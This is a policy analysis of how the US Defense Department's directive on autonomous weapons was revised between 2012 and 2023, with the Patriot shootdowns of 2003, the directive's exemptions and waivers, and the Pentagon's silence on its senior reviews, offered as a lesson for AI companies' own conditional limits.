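# How US limits on autonomous weapons have been loosened since 2012, and what this suggests about AI companies' own limits

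## What a capability-conditional limit is, and why the Pentagon adopted one

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued the world's first national policy on such weapons. Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", allows them if they pass tests and, for some kinds, a review by senior officials. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, and in June 2026 the president ordered another update.

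Some AI companies now have limits of a similar form. The clearest example is from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which considers today's AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Limits like these amount to "not yet". They may end because the technology becomes good enough or because the people in charge lower their standards for it. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, since either way a weapon that was off limits enters service.

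### Three kinds of rule

A capability-conditional limit forbids or restricts a use of a technology until someone has shown that the technology is good enough for it. Under the directive, for example, an aircraft that finds and attacks enemy bombers on its own must go through testing and get approval from three senior officials before any unit may have it.

An absolute ban forbids a use however good the technology becomes. US nuclear policy contains something close to one. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in Michael Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), commits the United States "in all cases" to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A later administration could drop that commitment, but not on the grounds that a system had passed its tests, because the commitment does not depend on test results.

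Other rules only require compliance with existing law. The directive also has a rule of this kind, which requires lawyers to review each weapon that comes up for senior approval. A weapon that nobody could use in line with the law of war would fail that review, but Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, notes that this is true of any weapon, autonomous or not. Such a rule gives officials no new reason to hold a weapon back, and it changes only when the law does.

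### The five parts, and how each can give way

A capability-conditional limit might, for example, bar an armed ground robot from firing on vehicles by itself until it has been shown to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Such a limit has five parts: the condition, the evidence that counts toward it, the people who judge that evidence, the exceptions, and the procedure for revising the rule. Someone could weaken any one part without changing the others.

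| Part | The rule as first written | A weaker version of this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The robot mistakes fewer than 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one | The robot's error rate is "acceptable" |
| Evidence | Field trials against a team that uses decoys | Computer simulations without decoys |
| Judge | A test office with no stake in the robot | The office that is buying the robot |
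| Exceptions | Only an emergency waiver from the secretary of defense | The waiver, plus all robots that guard convoys |
| Revision | Every five years, with published reasons | At any time, by internal memo |

Only the first change alters the stated number. After any of the others, a spokesperson could still truthfully say that the standard was one in a thousand. The wording of the real directive has shifted in this way. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons work as expected and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. He calls this a softer requirement.

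Now suppose that the robot makes only one error in 4,000 in the original field trials, and the independent office certifies it. The robot may now fire, but the limit hasn't loosened, because the robot met its condition. Loosening is a change that allows more uses on the same or weaker evidence. It isn't necessarily a mistake, since the first threshold may have been needlessly strict, or a war may have made delay more dangerous than error. A limit can also loosen without any change to its text, if crews stop following a restriction and their commanders approve.

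### The Patriot shootdowns

Something like this happened to the Patriot, an air defense system that the US Army first fielded in January 1984. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize every shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how a restriction on automatic mode gave way. The software for that mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and radar tracks are easier to confuse, and early studies found the software too "brittle" for the job. The Army's guidance therefore told crews not to use automatic mode.

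In the 1991 Gulf War, engagements with Iraq's Scud missiles were too fast and too complex for a person to handle step by step, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was impressed and kept relying on that mode after the war, while it cut its crews' training and experience. Hawley argued for caution in 1992, by his own account without success. The Army did have new evidence from combat, and it had no slower option against ballistic missiles. But that evidence was about Scuds, and there were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during the war. Nobody had fixed the known weakness in telling one kind of track from another, so the Army had loosened its limit without meeting the condition.

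During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. A British Ministry of Defence summary quoted in The Register (2004) dates the loss to the early hours of March 23, local time, while *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre's 2016 report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives March 24. Patriot's software misidentified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The electronic system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have caught the error, but it failed. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated Patriot's performance and noted that the same fault had appeared in many training exercises. The battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person still had to approve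 the shot. The operator trusted the software's identification and approved it, and the Tornado's crew died.

After that, commanders put launchers on standby, which let the batteries stay in automatic mode without firing. On April 2, radar interference produced a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused a missile to launch at the false target. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley says the missile's seeker found the jet nearby, though according to CNAS, Army investigators never fully established why the missile hit it.

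Patriot's failure rate depends on what the two shootdowns are measured against. Patriot fired in 11 engagements during the campaign, so the shootdowns made up 18 percent, a rate that Army investigators called "unacceptable". But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in a theater with some 60 Patriot batteries, and the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of opportunities for a Patriot to encounter a friendly aircraft. Measured against those opportunities, the failure rate was tiny. Anyone writing a numerical safety condition for Patriot would have had to pick one of these denominators, and the choice would have decided whether the system passed.

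### Where the 2012 directive came from

The Pentagon calls such an event an "unintended engagement". The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), uses the term for force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Its stated purpose is to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful.

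Scharre's report explains why autonomy might make these failures worse. A pilot fires a HARM, a US anti-radar missile, at a particular known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, circles over a wide area for hours and attacks any enemy radar it detects. If both sometimes mistook a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar, the HARM could hit only what fell within its narrow view during the short time its seeker was on, and the pilot could stop firing after one bad shot. The Harpy would have far longer to find a wrong target, and it might be impossible to recall the ones already in the air. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep making the mistake until it ran out of ammunition. Every weapon in a fleet with the same software could make the mistake at once, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to err in the same way at the same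 moment. Scharre grants that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but he worries about how large its failures could be.

Ashton Carter, who signed the directive as deputy secretary of defense, had a more personal reason. In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Carter, 2022), he recalls picturing himself in front of news cameras the morning after an airstrike had killed bystanders, having to answer that "the machine did it", which he thought immoral. Neither Carter's essay nor Scharre's report names the Patriot shootdowns as the cause of the directive, so the shootdowns are best taken as an example of what its drafters feared.

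*Terminating the Terminator* (Wallach, 2013) gives a less flattering account, reading the directive as an attempt to calm the public and head off restrictions. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had called for an international ban on "killer robots" on November 19, 2012, two days before the date on the directive. A working group can hardly have drafted it in two days, but the wish to keep autonomous weapons an option was real. As the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted at the time, the Defense Science Board had urged the Pentagon that same summer to "more aggressively use autonomy". The directive set out how to get an autonomous weapon approved, so it served both that aim and Carter's.

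### Three classes of weapon

The Pentagon classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most homing missiles, including HARM, are in this class. An *autonomous weapon system*, such as the Harpy, selects and engages targets by itself once someone activates it. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system*, which the 2012 text called "human-supervised", does the same while a person watches and can stop it. The Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, joins this class when its operator switches it to automatic because more missiles are coming in than a person can track.

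The classification depends only on whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. A missile that steers itself to a target a person chose is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. A weapon can also be autonomous without modern AI. The Harpy, a design several decades old, chooses targets by comparing radar signals with a stored library.

The boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. The Department of Defense's reissued directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes an awkward case in which a commander sends a drone swarm after one formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by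 one, it is unclear whether a person has still selected the targets. The same article discusses the Altius, a drone that the defense company Anduril has marketed as a weapon that an operator supervises. Anduril's chief executive, however, said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each attack. A change of procedure, with no new hardware, could move the Altius from one class to another, as flipping a switch does for a Patriot.

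### No ban, and no "human in the loop"

US policy neither forbids autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", someone who approves each attack, though many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes two senior officers who misunderstood the policy, a four-star general and a colonel. The colonel, who worked on defenses against drones, thought that policy forbade him to use autonomy that the directive expressly allows without senior review.

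Outsiders made similar mistakes from the start. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) acknowledged that the directive was not a ban. But it took the directive to restrict fully autonomous weapons to non-lethal force for up to ten years, unless senior officials granted a waiver, and to require a human in the loop for lethal decisions. The ten-year figure probably came from the Pentagon's routine ten-year review of its directives. Mark Gubrud, an opponent of such weapons, read the text more accurately. In *US killer robot policy*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, he complained that people had "widely misperceived" the policy as cautious.

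The actual standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz illustrates it with a future air-to-air missile. A commander authorizes the attack and an operator launches the missile, which then finds a target with its own vision software and cannot be called back. He thinks the two human decisions before launch are enough. Carter wrote that a "man in the loop" rule would have been "technically ignorant", since such machines are meant to act faster than people and often out of contact with them. Yet in the same essay he recalls assuring questioners, as secretary of defense from 2015 to 2017, that the Pentagon would not use truly autonomous systems to apply lethal force. The directive he signed contains no such promise, so the colonel's confusion is understandable.

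Requiring a human in the loop would also have guaranteed less than supporters hope, since there was one when the Tornado was shot down. But Horowitz complains that the misunderstanding deters the armed services from building weapons that the directive permits. If he is right, officers believed the rule was stricter than it was, and some of the apparent loosening may just be officers learning what the directive says.

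### A condition without a number

For weapons that need senior review, the directive is a capability-conditional limit in one important sense, because they are not allowed by default. Under the 2012 text, three top officials had to be satisfied, before development and again before fielding, that the weapon met a list of requirements. Before fielding, these included tests of its reliability under realistic conditions, with an enemy trying to defeat it.

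Allen counts 11 requirements and calls the review "incredibly rigorous". Horowitz calls it "a simple checklist" of things that every weapon should be able to show anyway. They disagree less than it seems, because most of the requirements repeat duties that weapon programs already had. The directive mainly adds a rule that a weapon is refused by default and needs three signatures to go ahead.

The directive sets no level of performance that a weapon must reach. It requires systems to be "sufficiently robust" and testing plans to aim at "a sufficient standard" given the harm an unintended engagement could do, but it specifies no error rate. In this sense it is only a procedure. In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), Scharre said something similar about its treatment of human control, describing the directive as a process for thinking through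 such weapons that leaves the overarching policy question unanswered.

There are decent reasons to leave the number out. A rate that is tolerable for a HARM could be disastrous for a drone that keeps firing, and the Patriot figures show how much a rate depends on the choice of denominator. But without a number, officials can accept a less reliable weapon under the same wording, and outsiders can't tell from the approval whether the weapon improved or the officials accepted more risk. Signs of loosening are therefore easier to find in the other four parts of the limit than in the condition. In 2023 the Pentagon made its under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expected to help settle how safe is safe enough, but the reissued directive gives no figure for these thresholds.

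## What the directive required in 2012 and what changed in 2023

Under both the 2012 directive (15 pages) and its 2023 replacement (24 pages), anyone in the Pentagon who wants to build a weapon with some autonomy has to settle the same questions in order: whether the directive covers the system, which class of weapon it is, whether an exemption applies, and, if none does, whether three senior officials will approve it. The 2023 revision made the senior review somewhat more demanding, but it also exempted more weapons from that review and made a waiver easier to request.

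### What the directive covers

Both versions exclude cyber weapons, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by hand, and unarmed vehicles. Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber weapons. The 2023 text adds an exclusion for "systems that are not weapon systems", which matters for software that helps people choose targets. The directive binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

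Research and prototyping don't require senior review. The first review comes just before a program enters "formal development", after its early technical work, and the second comes before fielding. The 2012 text defined neither "formal development" nor "fielding". The 2023 text defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, however it was purchased, and expressly includes prototypes. A military service that gives a weapon to a combat unit therefore can't avoid the second review by calling the weapon a prototype.

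Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on the phrase "specific target group", which the 2012 directive did not define. A developer could therefore have argued that an operator who sent a munition after "enemy T-72 tanks" had selected such a group. On that reading, the weapon would have counted as semi-autonomous and skipped the review. The 2023 definition rules this reading out, which tightened the limit for anyone who had relied on it. Scharre considers the definition the most significant clarification in the revision.

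The service developing the weapon makes the first judgment about its class. Since 2023 it has been able to consult the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel of staff from the Pentagon's policy, purchasing, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff. But the panel advises on this only "when requested".

### Exemptions from senior review

An exempt weapon skips the three signatures but not the tests, the legal review or the ordinary purchasing rules. The Department of Defense's 2012 text had three exemptions:

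- semi-autonomous weapons
- human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base or ship against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle, provided that they do not select humans as targets
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some radio jammers

Horowitz justifies the exemption for defensive systems by pointing out that they have protected bases and ships for decades. He thinks the ordinary reviews are enough for them.

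The 2023 text keeps all three but no longer requires a defensive weapon to be at the base or on the ship it protects, so the weapon can be elsewhere on a network. Scharre points out that under the old requirement, people near a malfunctioning weapon could shut it down by hand. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023), the new rule lets a weapon keep firing after the network has failed and its remote operator can no longer see what is happening. The directive itself is less clear. It requires an operator-supervised weapon to be designed so that a person can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and a design that depends on one fragile link might not qualify. But it doesn't explicitly require the weapon to cease fire when the link fails.

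The revision also exempted operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they attack equipment to defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". Under the 2012 text, a service needed three signatures before developing such a weapon for an uncrewed ship and three more before fielding it, but now it needs none. Scharre also noticed that the exemption for crewed ships applies only to "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks", while the one for uncrewed ships has no such condition. The omission is probably deliberate, because the directive's flowchart makes the same distinction.

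Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that a lot depends on the word "defending." A drone in enemy territory is in danger nearly all the time, so almost any weapon on it could count as defensive. Kallenborn imagines a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them. No senior official would have had to approve the weapon as long as it did not target people, even though tanks usually have people inside.

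Horowitz's argument from experience is weaker here. Guns like the Phalanx have a long record on crewed ships, whereas the Navy's uncrewed ships were still experimental in 2023. The best argument for the exemption is that the gun may be identical on both ships, but an uncrewed ship has no one on board to notice that something has gone wrong.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also changed. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform had to be designed so that it would not attack targets no person had selected, even if it lost communications. The Pentagon deleted that rule in 2023 and limited the exemption to weapons "without any modes of operation in which they are intended to function" autonomously. Both versions require senior review for a drone that is meant to pick its own targets when an enemy jams it. But if a drone might do this only because of a software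 fault, the 2012 rule specifically required designers to prevent it, while the 2023 text relies on the general duty to minimize failures. However, the new wording about modes also covers crewed platforms, which the 2012 rule did not.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive also makes exemptions easier to trace. It requires the under secretary for acquisition to have programs document any finding that a weapon is exempt from the review, before development and again before fielding. Scharre writes that the purchasing process previously had no step that required anyone to check whether a weapon needed the review.

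### Tests that apply to every weapon

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, exempt or not, go through verification, which checks that the hardware and software meet their specifications, and validation, which checks that they do their intended job. The services then test the weapon during development and under realistic operating conditions, against an adversary who adapts. Testers must also analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behavior that nobody designed and that appears only when the system operates in a complex environment.

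The tests and training are supposed to show that the weapon completes its attacks within the time its commander intended, and otherwise stops or requests operator input. The 2023 text adds that the attacks must also stay within the intended "geographic area." Scharre correctly concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on time and area. But the commander's intentions determine those limits, and the directive sets no maximum for either.

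For weapons that use AI, the revision requires testing whether the AI is robust and whether engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. Designers must also make the technology and its data sources suitably transparent to the people who work with them. The testing rules now apply to every purchasing route, including fast-track purchases.

The 2023 directive gave officials more discretion over retesting. In 2012, any change made after the initial operational tests called for a regression test, which checks that new software hasn't broken a safety feature that used to work. Each new operating state also needed its own tests. The 2023 text keeps most of this but adds "as directed by" the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and calls for "appropriate and tailored" tests. Scharre welcomes the freedom to choose methods because the technology moves fast. The new wording also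 makes the amount of retesting depend more on what the director's office asks for.

The directive has always required developers to minimize failures. Since 2023, its glossary has defined this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and has specified that it doesn't mean "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch responds that some weapons should never engage targets. The glossary's position is logical, because any weapon that fires carries some risk of hitting the wrong thing. But the definition also allows the needs of the mission to count in deciding whether a weapon is safe enough.

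### What the three officials must confirm

A weapon with no exemption comes up for senior review twice. Before formal development, the officials must confirm that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force
- the weapon is designed to finish an attack within the intended time and, since 2023, the intended area, or else to stop or ask an operator
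- the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and things that are not targets (new in 2023)
- safety features, protection against tampering, and cybersecurity minimize failures
- plans exist for realistic tests, to a standard that fits the harm a mistake could do
- plans exist for following the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, if the weapon uses AI (new in 2023)
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review

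Before a weapon is fielded, the officials look for results, where at the earlier review they accepted plans. Tests must have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, crews must have training that covers what the weapon can't do, and lawyers must have finished the full legal review. The 2023 text adds that someone must monitor the weapon for changes that could cause failures, and that engineers must have shown they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. It also repeats the AI ethics requirement from the earlier review. The two lists together had 11 items in 2012 and now have 14.

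Under the AI ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Most of these principles are too general to rule out a weapon by themselves, but "governable" includes the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Horowitz's imagined missile, which nobody can call back after launch, would seem to fail a strict reading of that requirement.

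Under the 2012 directive, the same three officials had to sign off before development and again before fielding: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Pentagon split the acquisition post in two in 2018. Since 2023 the under secretary for research and engineering has had to sign off before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The vice chairman replaced the chairman at both stages.

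Since 2023, a weapon must also go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures come to differ substantially from what the officials approved. Scharre calls this "particularly consequential". It may be the most demanding addition for weapons whose software changes often, though someone still has to decide what counts as substantial.

### The waiver

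Under both versions, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in an emergency. The 2012 text allowed the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to request a waiver. The 2023 text lists four officials and uses "or", so any one of them can make the request, and Scharre infers that the others need not agree.

Scharre did not comment on another change in the same paragraph. In 2012 a waiver could cover everything in the senior review "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 version drops those words, so a waiver can now also lift the senior review's own legal review, which lawyers carry out in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel. A different part of the directive still requires the services to have lawyers review every weapon they buy or modify. A waiver does not lift that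 requirement, the testing rules or the requirement for appropriate human judgment. A weapon that receives a waiver therefore still gets a legal review, but the general counsel is no longer guaranteed a part in it.

### The versions side by side

| Provision | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense of crewed bases and ships | Exempt if the weapon is on site or on board | Also exempt if it is elsewhere on a network | Looser: more weapons skip review |
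| Defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if an operator supervises and the targets are equipment | Looser: more weapons skip review |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | Rule deleted; any intended autonomous mode rules out the semi-autonomous exemption | Slightly looser: no specific duty to prevent accidental selection |
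| Waiver request | Three officials | Any one of four | Looser: fewer people have to agree |
| Legal review under a waiver | Protected | The services' own legal review remains | Slightly looser: the general counsel may have no part |
| Purpose of testing | "Ensure" that weapons work | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do | Looser: a weaker standard of proof |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | Excludes types and models of target | Tighter: fewer weapons count as semi-autonomous |
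| Bounds on an attack | Time | Time and area | Tighter: one more condition |
| Modified weapons | New tests | New tests and, after substantial changes, new senior review | Tighter: old approvals don't carry over |
| Record of exemptions | None | Required twice | Tighter: someone has to justify each one |
| AI ethics principles | None | Required for weapons that use AI | Tighter, but in general terms |
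| Approving officials | Three at each stage | Three at each stage, with the vice chairman in place of the chairman | Neutral |
| Operator | "Human operator" | "Operator" | Neutral: both glossaries define an operator as a person |
| Flowchart | None | One page | Neutral: it restates the rules |
| Working group | None | Advises, but doesn't decide | Neutral |
| Expiry | Lapses in November 2022 unless renewed (clause removed in 2017) | None | Neutral: a lapse would have ended the review too |

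As first issued, the directive was to expire on November 21, 2022, unless the Pentagon reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. The Department of Defense removed this expiry clause when it amended the directive in May 2017, but described the changes as "administrative" updates to titles and references. The removal did little harm, since the Pentagon's ten-year rule for reviewing its directives remained. But the official summary didn't mention it, which is a good reason to compare the texts before accepting that a revision is minor.

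### One munition under both versions

A loitering munition, a drone like the Harpy, might search an area for enemy vehicles. Its onboard image classifier would check one picture after another until it found, say, a Russian tank. Horowitz described something similar to Jordan Schneider in a March 2026 interview, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

At first, an operator watches the video and picks a truck, and the munition homes in on it. Both versions of the directive treat this as semi-autonomous, so it needs tests and a legal review but no senior review. If an enemy jams the link during the dive, the munition may still attack the truck, because a person chose it. Horowitz says some Ukrainian drones have this sort of "last-mile autonomy". The versions differ slightly if the munition also loses sight of the truck. If a munition counts as an uncrewed platform, the 2012 text required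 a design that would keep it from choosing another truck. The 2023 text has only the general rules on failures and on stopping or asking the operator for input.

If the developer then adds software that lets the munition select any military vehicle it recognizes once an enemy has jammed its link, the munition becomes an autonomous weapon. No exemption applies, because it is used to hunt targets rather than to defend, it carries explosives, and nobody can supervise it while the link is down. Both versions of the directive require senior review before development and again before fielding, and the 2023 version explicitly applies this to modifications of an existing non-autonomous weapon. Under the 2012 version, the developer could at least have argued that the operator selected the targets by marking a search area on a map. Since 2023, that argument works only if the vehicles are a discrete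 group, such as a particular convoy.

Finally, the Navy puts the munition on an uncrewed ship near a hostile coast to look for trucks that carry anti-ship missiles. An operator can call the munition off. Under the 2012 text it needs both reviews, because the ship has no crew. Under the 2023 text it is exempt from senior review if hunting those trucks counts as defending the ship. The same munition would be harder to exempt on a crewed ship, because the exemption there covers only local defense to intercept an attack, and trucks that haven't fired are not yet attacking. So without senior approval, an uncrewed ship may now carry a more aggressive weapon than a crewed one. If the munition also kept its software for choosing targets when jammed, it would be doubtful whether an operator still supervised it, and a careful lawyer would send it to review.

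### A language model that recommends targets

Suppose next that a language model reads intelligence reports and gives an officer a ranked list of vehicles to attack. The officer chooses one, and a crew launches the munition at it. The munition is semi-autonomous, as before, but the model's status depends on which system it is part of.

In both versions, semi-autonomous weapons include those that use autonomy to bring potential targets to an operator's attention. A model that does this as part of a munition's own control system therefore has to meet the directive's requirements for testing, human judgment and, since 2023, AI ethics. It doesn't need senior review, because a person still chooses the targets. If the model instead runs at a headquarters and could supply targets for any weapon, it is probably not part of a weapon system, in which case the directive doesn't apply to it. The boundary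 depends on the meaning of "weapon system", for which the directive refers readers to the Pentagon's general dictionary.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover AI that recommends targets or ranks courses of action for commanders. This is true of tools used at headquarters, but not always of software built into a weapon. The 2012 text already had this gap because it covered only weapon systems, and the 2023 exclusion made that limit explicit.

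The gap matters because a person who approves a machine's suggestion may add little, as in the Tornado shootdown. Horowitz told Schneider that he worries more about senior leaders trusting such tools too much than about a rogue drone swarm. His example was the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon dashboard that combines battlefield information and may offer commanders increasingly specific recommendations.

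### Did the revision loosen the limit?

When the revision came out, Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" and attributed its timing to the ten-year rule, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also sees it as a clarification rather than a substantial change, one that corrected Pentagon leaders who had mistaken the old directive for a barrier. But her claim that the 2012 policy placed no restrictions on development or use goes too far, because a weapon without an exemption or a waiver needed approval. In the 2023 flowchart, the instruction for weapons that fail to get approval is "Do not develop or field the system."

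Human Rights Watch agrees that the revision was not radical, and criticizes it largely for that reason. The Pentagon kept the waiver and still did not explain what level of human judgment is "appropriate". The group welcomes the limit on geographic area but objects to several wording changes. The definition of an unintended engagement, for example, used to cover "damage" to things that operators did not mean to target and now covers "the use of force against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that this leaves out indirect harm to civilians. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The worry is legitimate but probably overstated, because both versions also include unacceptable collateral damage.

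Several experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the revision would make autonomous weapons easier to build because the procedure was now usable. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association saw it as "a green light to commanders and project managers", who could now see what they had to do. Scharre said the old directive had required a review without explaining how to start one. Mary Wareham, who helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called the result "not a policy of self-restraint". Horowitz's later writing partly supports them, as it lists the misreading of the old directive inside the Pentagon among the reasons for the update.

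A clearer procedure does not in itself loosen the limit. If more weapons go through the review because program managers now understand it, each still has to satisfy the officials on 14 points, up from 11. Klare could be right about the green light even if the limit has not loosened.

The 2023 revision loosened the directive through its exemptions and waiver. It kept the wording of the central standard of human judgment, the part that diplomats and journalists quote. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the revision "doesn't change the approval requirements". That is fair for weapons that still have to go through review, but it is not true of an autonomous gun on an uncrewed ship, which needed six signatures before January 2023 and none afterwards. The directive contains no new evidence about such guns, so this is loosening in the strict sense of allowing more uses on the same evidence.

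### From the text to practice

The 2012 and 2023 texts specify which approvals a weapon needs, but they can't show how broadly a service's lawyers interpret "defending", how much risk officials accept, or how often anyone has held a review. Practice can be stricter than the text, as it was when officers mistakenly believed there was a ban, or looser, as it was with Patriot's automatic mode. An exemption has no practical effect until someone builds a weapon that uses it. The best evidence on the new exemptions would be the written findings that programs have had to make since 2023, but the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish them.

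## How often the senior review was used

Pentagon officials said in 2019 and again in 2022 that no weapon had yet needed the full senior review. Since January 2023 they have declined to say whether any has.

### A decade without a review

The 2019 statement followed a public relations blunder by the Army. On a federal contracting website, the Army had asked companies for technology to "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than the crews of ground combat vehicles could by hand. It intended the system, called ATLAS, to help soldiers spot and aim at targets, and a person would still decide whether to fire. But the notice led to headlines about killing machines. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) raised the possibility that the directive's waiver was being used to hide weapons with lethal AI. Elissa Smith, a Pentagon spokesperson, replied, "To date,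 no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review".

Her wording doesn't rule out waivers, because a weapon with a waiver isn't required to undergo the review either. In 2019 Breaking Defense took her answer as a denial. In 2023 it read the same sentence more cautiously, as meaning that either no program had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or any program that did had received a waiver. It gave no example of a waiver.

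The Congressional Research Service (CRS) made a weaker statement in a primer first issued the same month. It knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, because it knew of no US program to develop such a weapon. Human Rights Watch quotes that sentence from a version updated in November 2022. CRS was relying on public information, so its primer adds little to Smith's statement.

Horowitz was better placed to know, because in 2022 he had just taken charge of the Pentagon office responsible for the directive. He confirmed at a conference that no part of the department had yet triggered the complete review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022). He nevertheless thought the policy had succeeded so far, because it had established a firm commitment to human judgment. That may be true, but the review can't be evidence for it, because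 it had not yet been used in full.

If there were no reviews, the three senior officials never approved or refused a weapon, so their record doesn't show whether they would have been strict or lax. When Allen called the review "incredibly rigorous" in 2022, he could only have meant the requirements on paper. The lack of reviews also means that any autonomous weapon in US service by then had got there without passing the review's 11 points.

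### Silence since 2023

The Pentagon reissued the directive on January 25, 2023. Five days later, campaigners at a briefing asked an official whether any weapon had gone through the review under the old version. He said the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fell under the directive, but that he couldn't comment on individual ones, Human Rights Watch reports.

Reporters could not find out either. Brandi Vincent asked the Pentagon about the reviews repeatedly over several months for DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Horowitz and a spokesperson declined to discuss particular weapons. When Vincent asked whether the Pentagon had assessed any autonomous weapons at all, and whether silence was now official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add and gave no reason. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit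 may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that in November 2023 a spokeswoman also refused to tell the Associated Press whether a formal assessment was under way.

At a conference in August 2023, an unnamed senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process." The expert said the details were classified but that the Pentagon was putting the rigor of the new text into practice. This suggests that at least one weapon had entered the review, but the evidence is weak. "Started" could mean that the three officials were reviewing a weapon, or only that the new working group had begun to sort out which weapons needed their approval.

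The Pentagon's refusal to discuss particular weapons doesn't explain why it won't give the total number of reviews, which would identify none of them. Withholding the total doesn't show that it has risen above zero, even though the Pentagon was willing to give it when it was zero. An agency that expects to hold reviews has a reason to stop answering before the first one, because if it said "none" every year until then, its first refusal would reveal that a review had taken place.

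The March update of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) no longer includes the sentence stating that no reviews were known. It gives no count of reviews and reports that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has or is developing such weapons. CRS may have dropped the sentence because it learned something new, or because it could no longer vouch for the claim.

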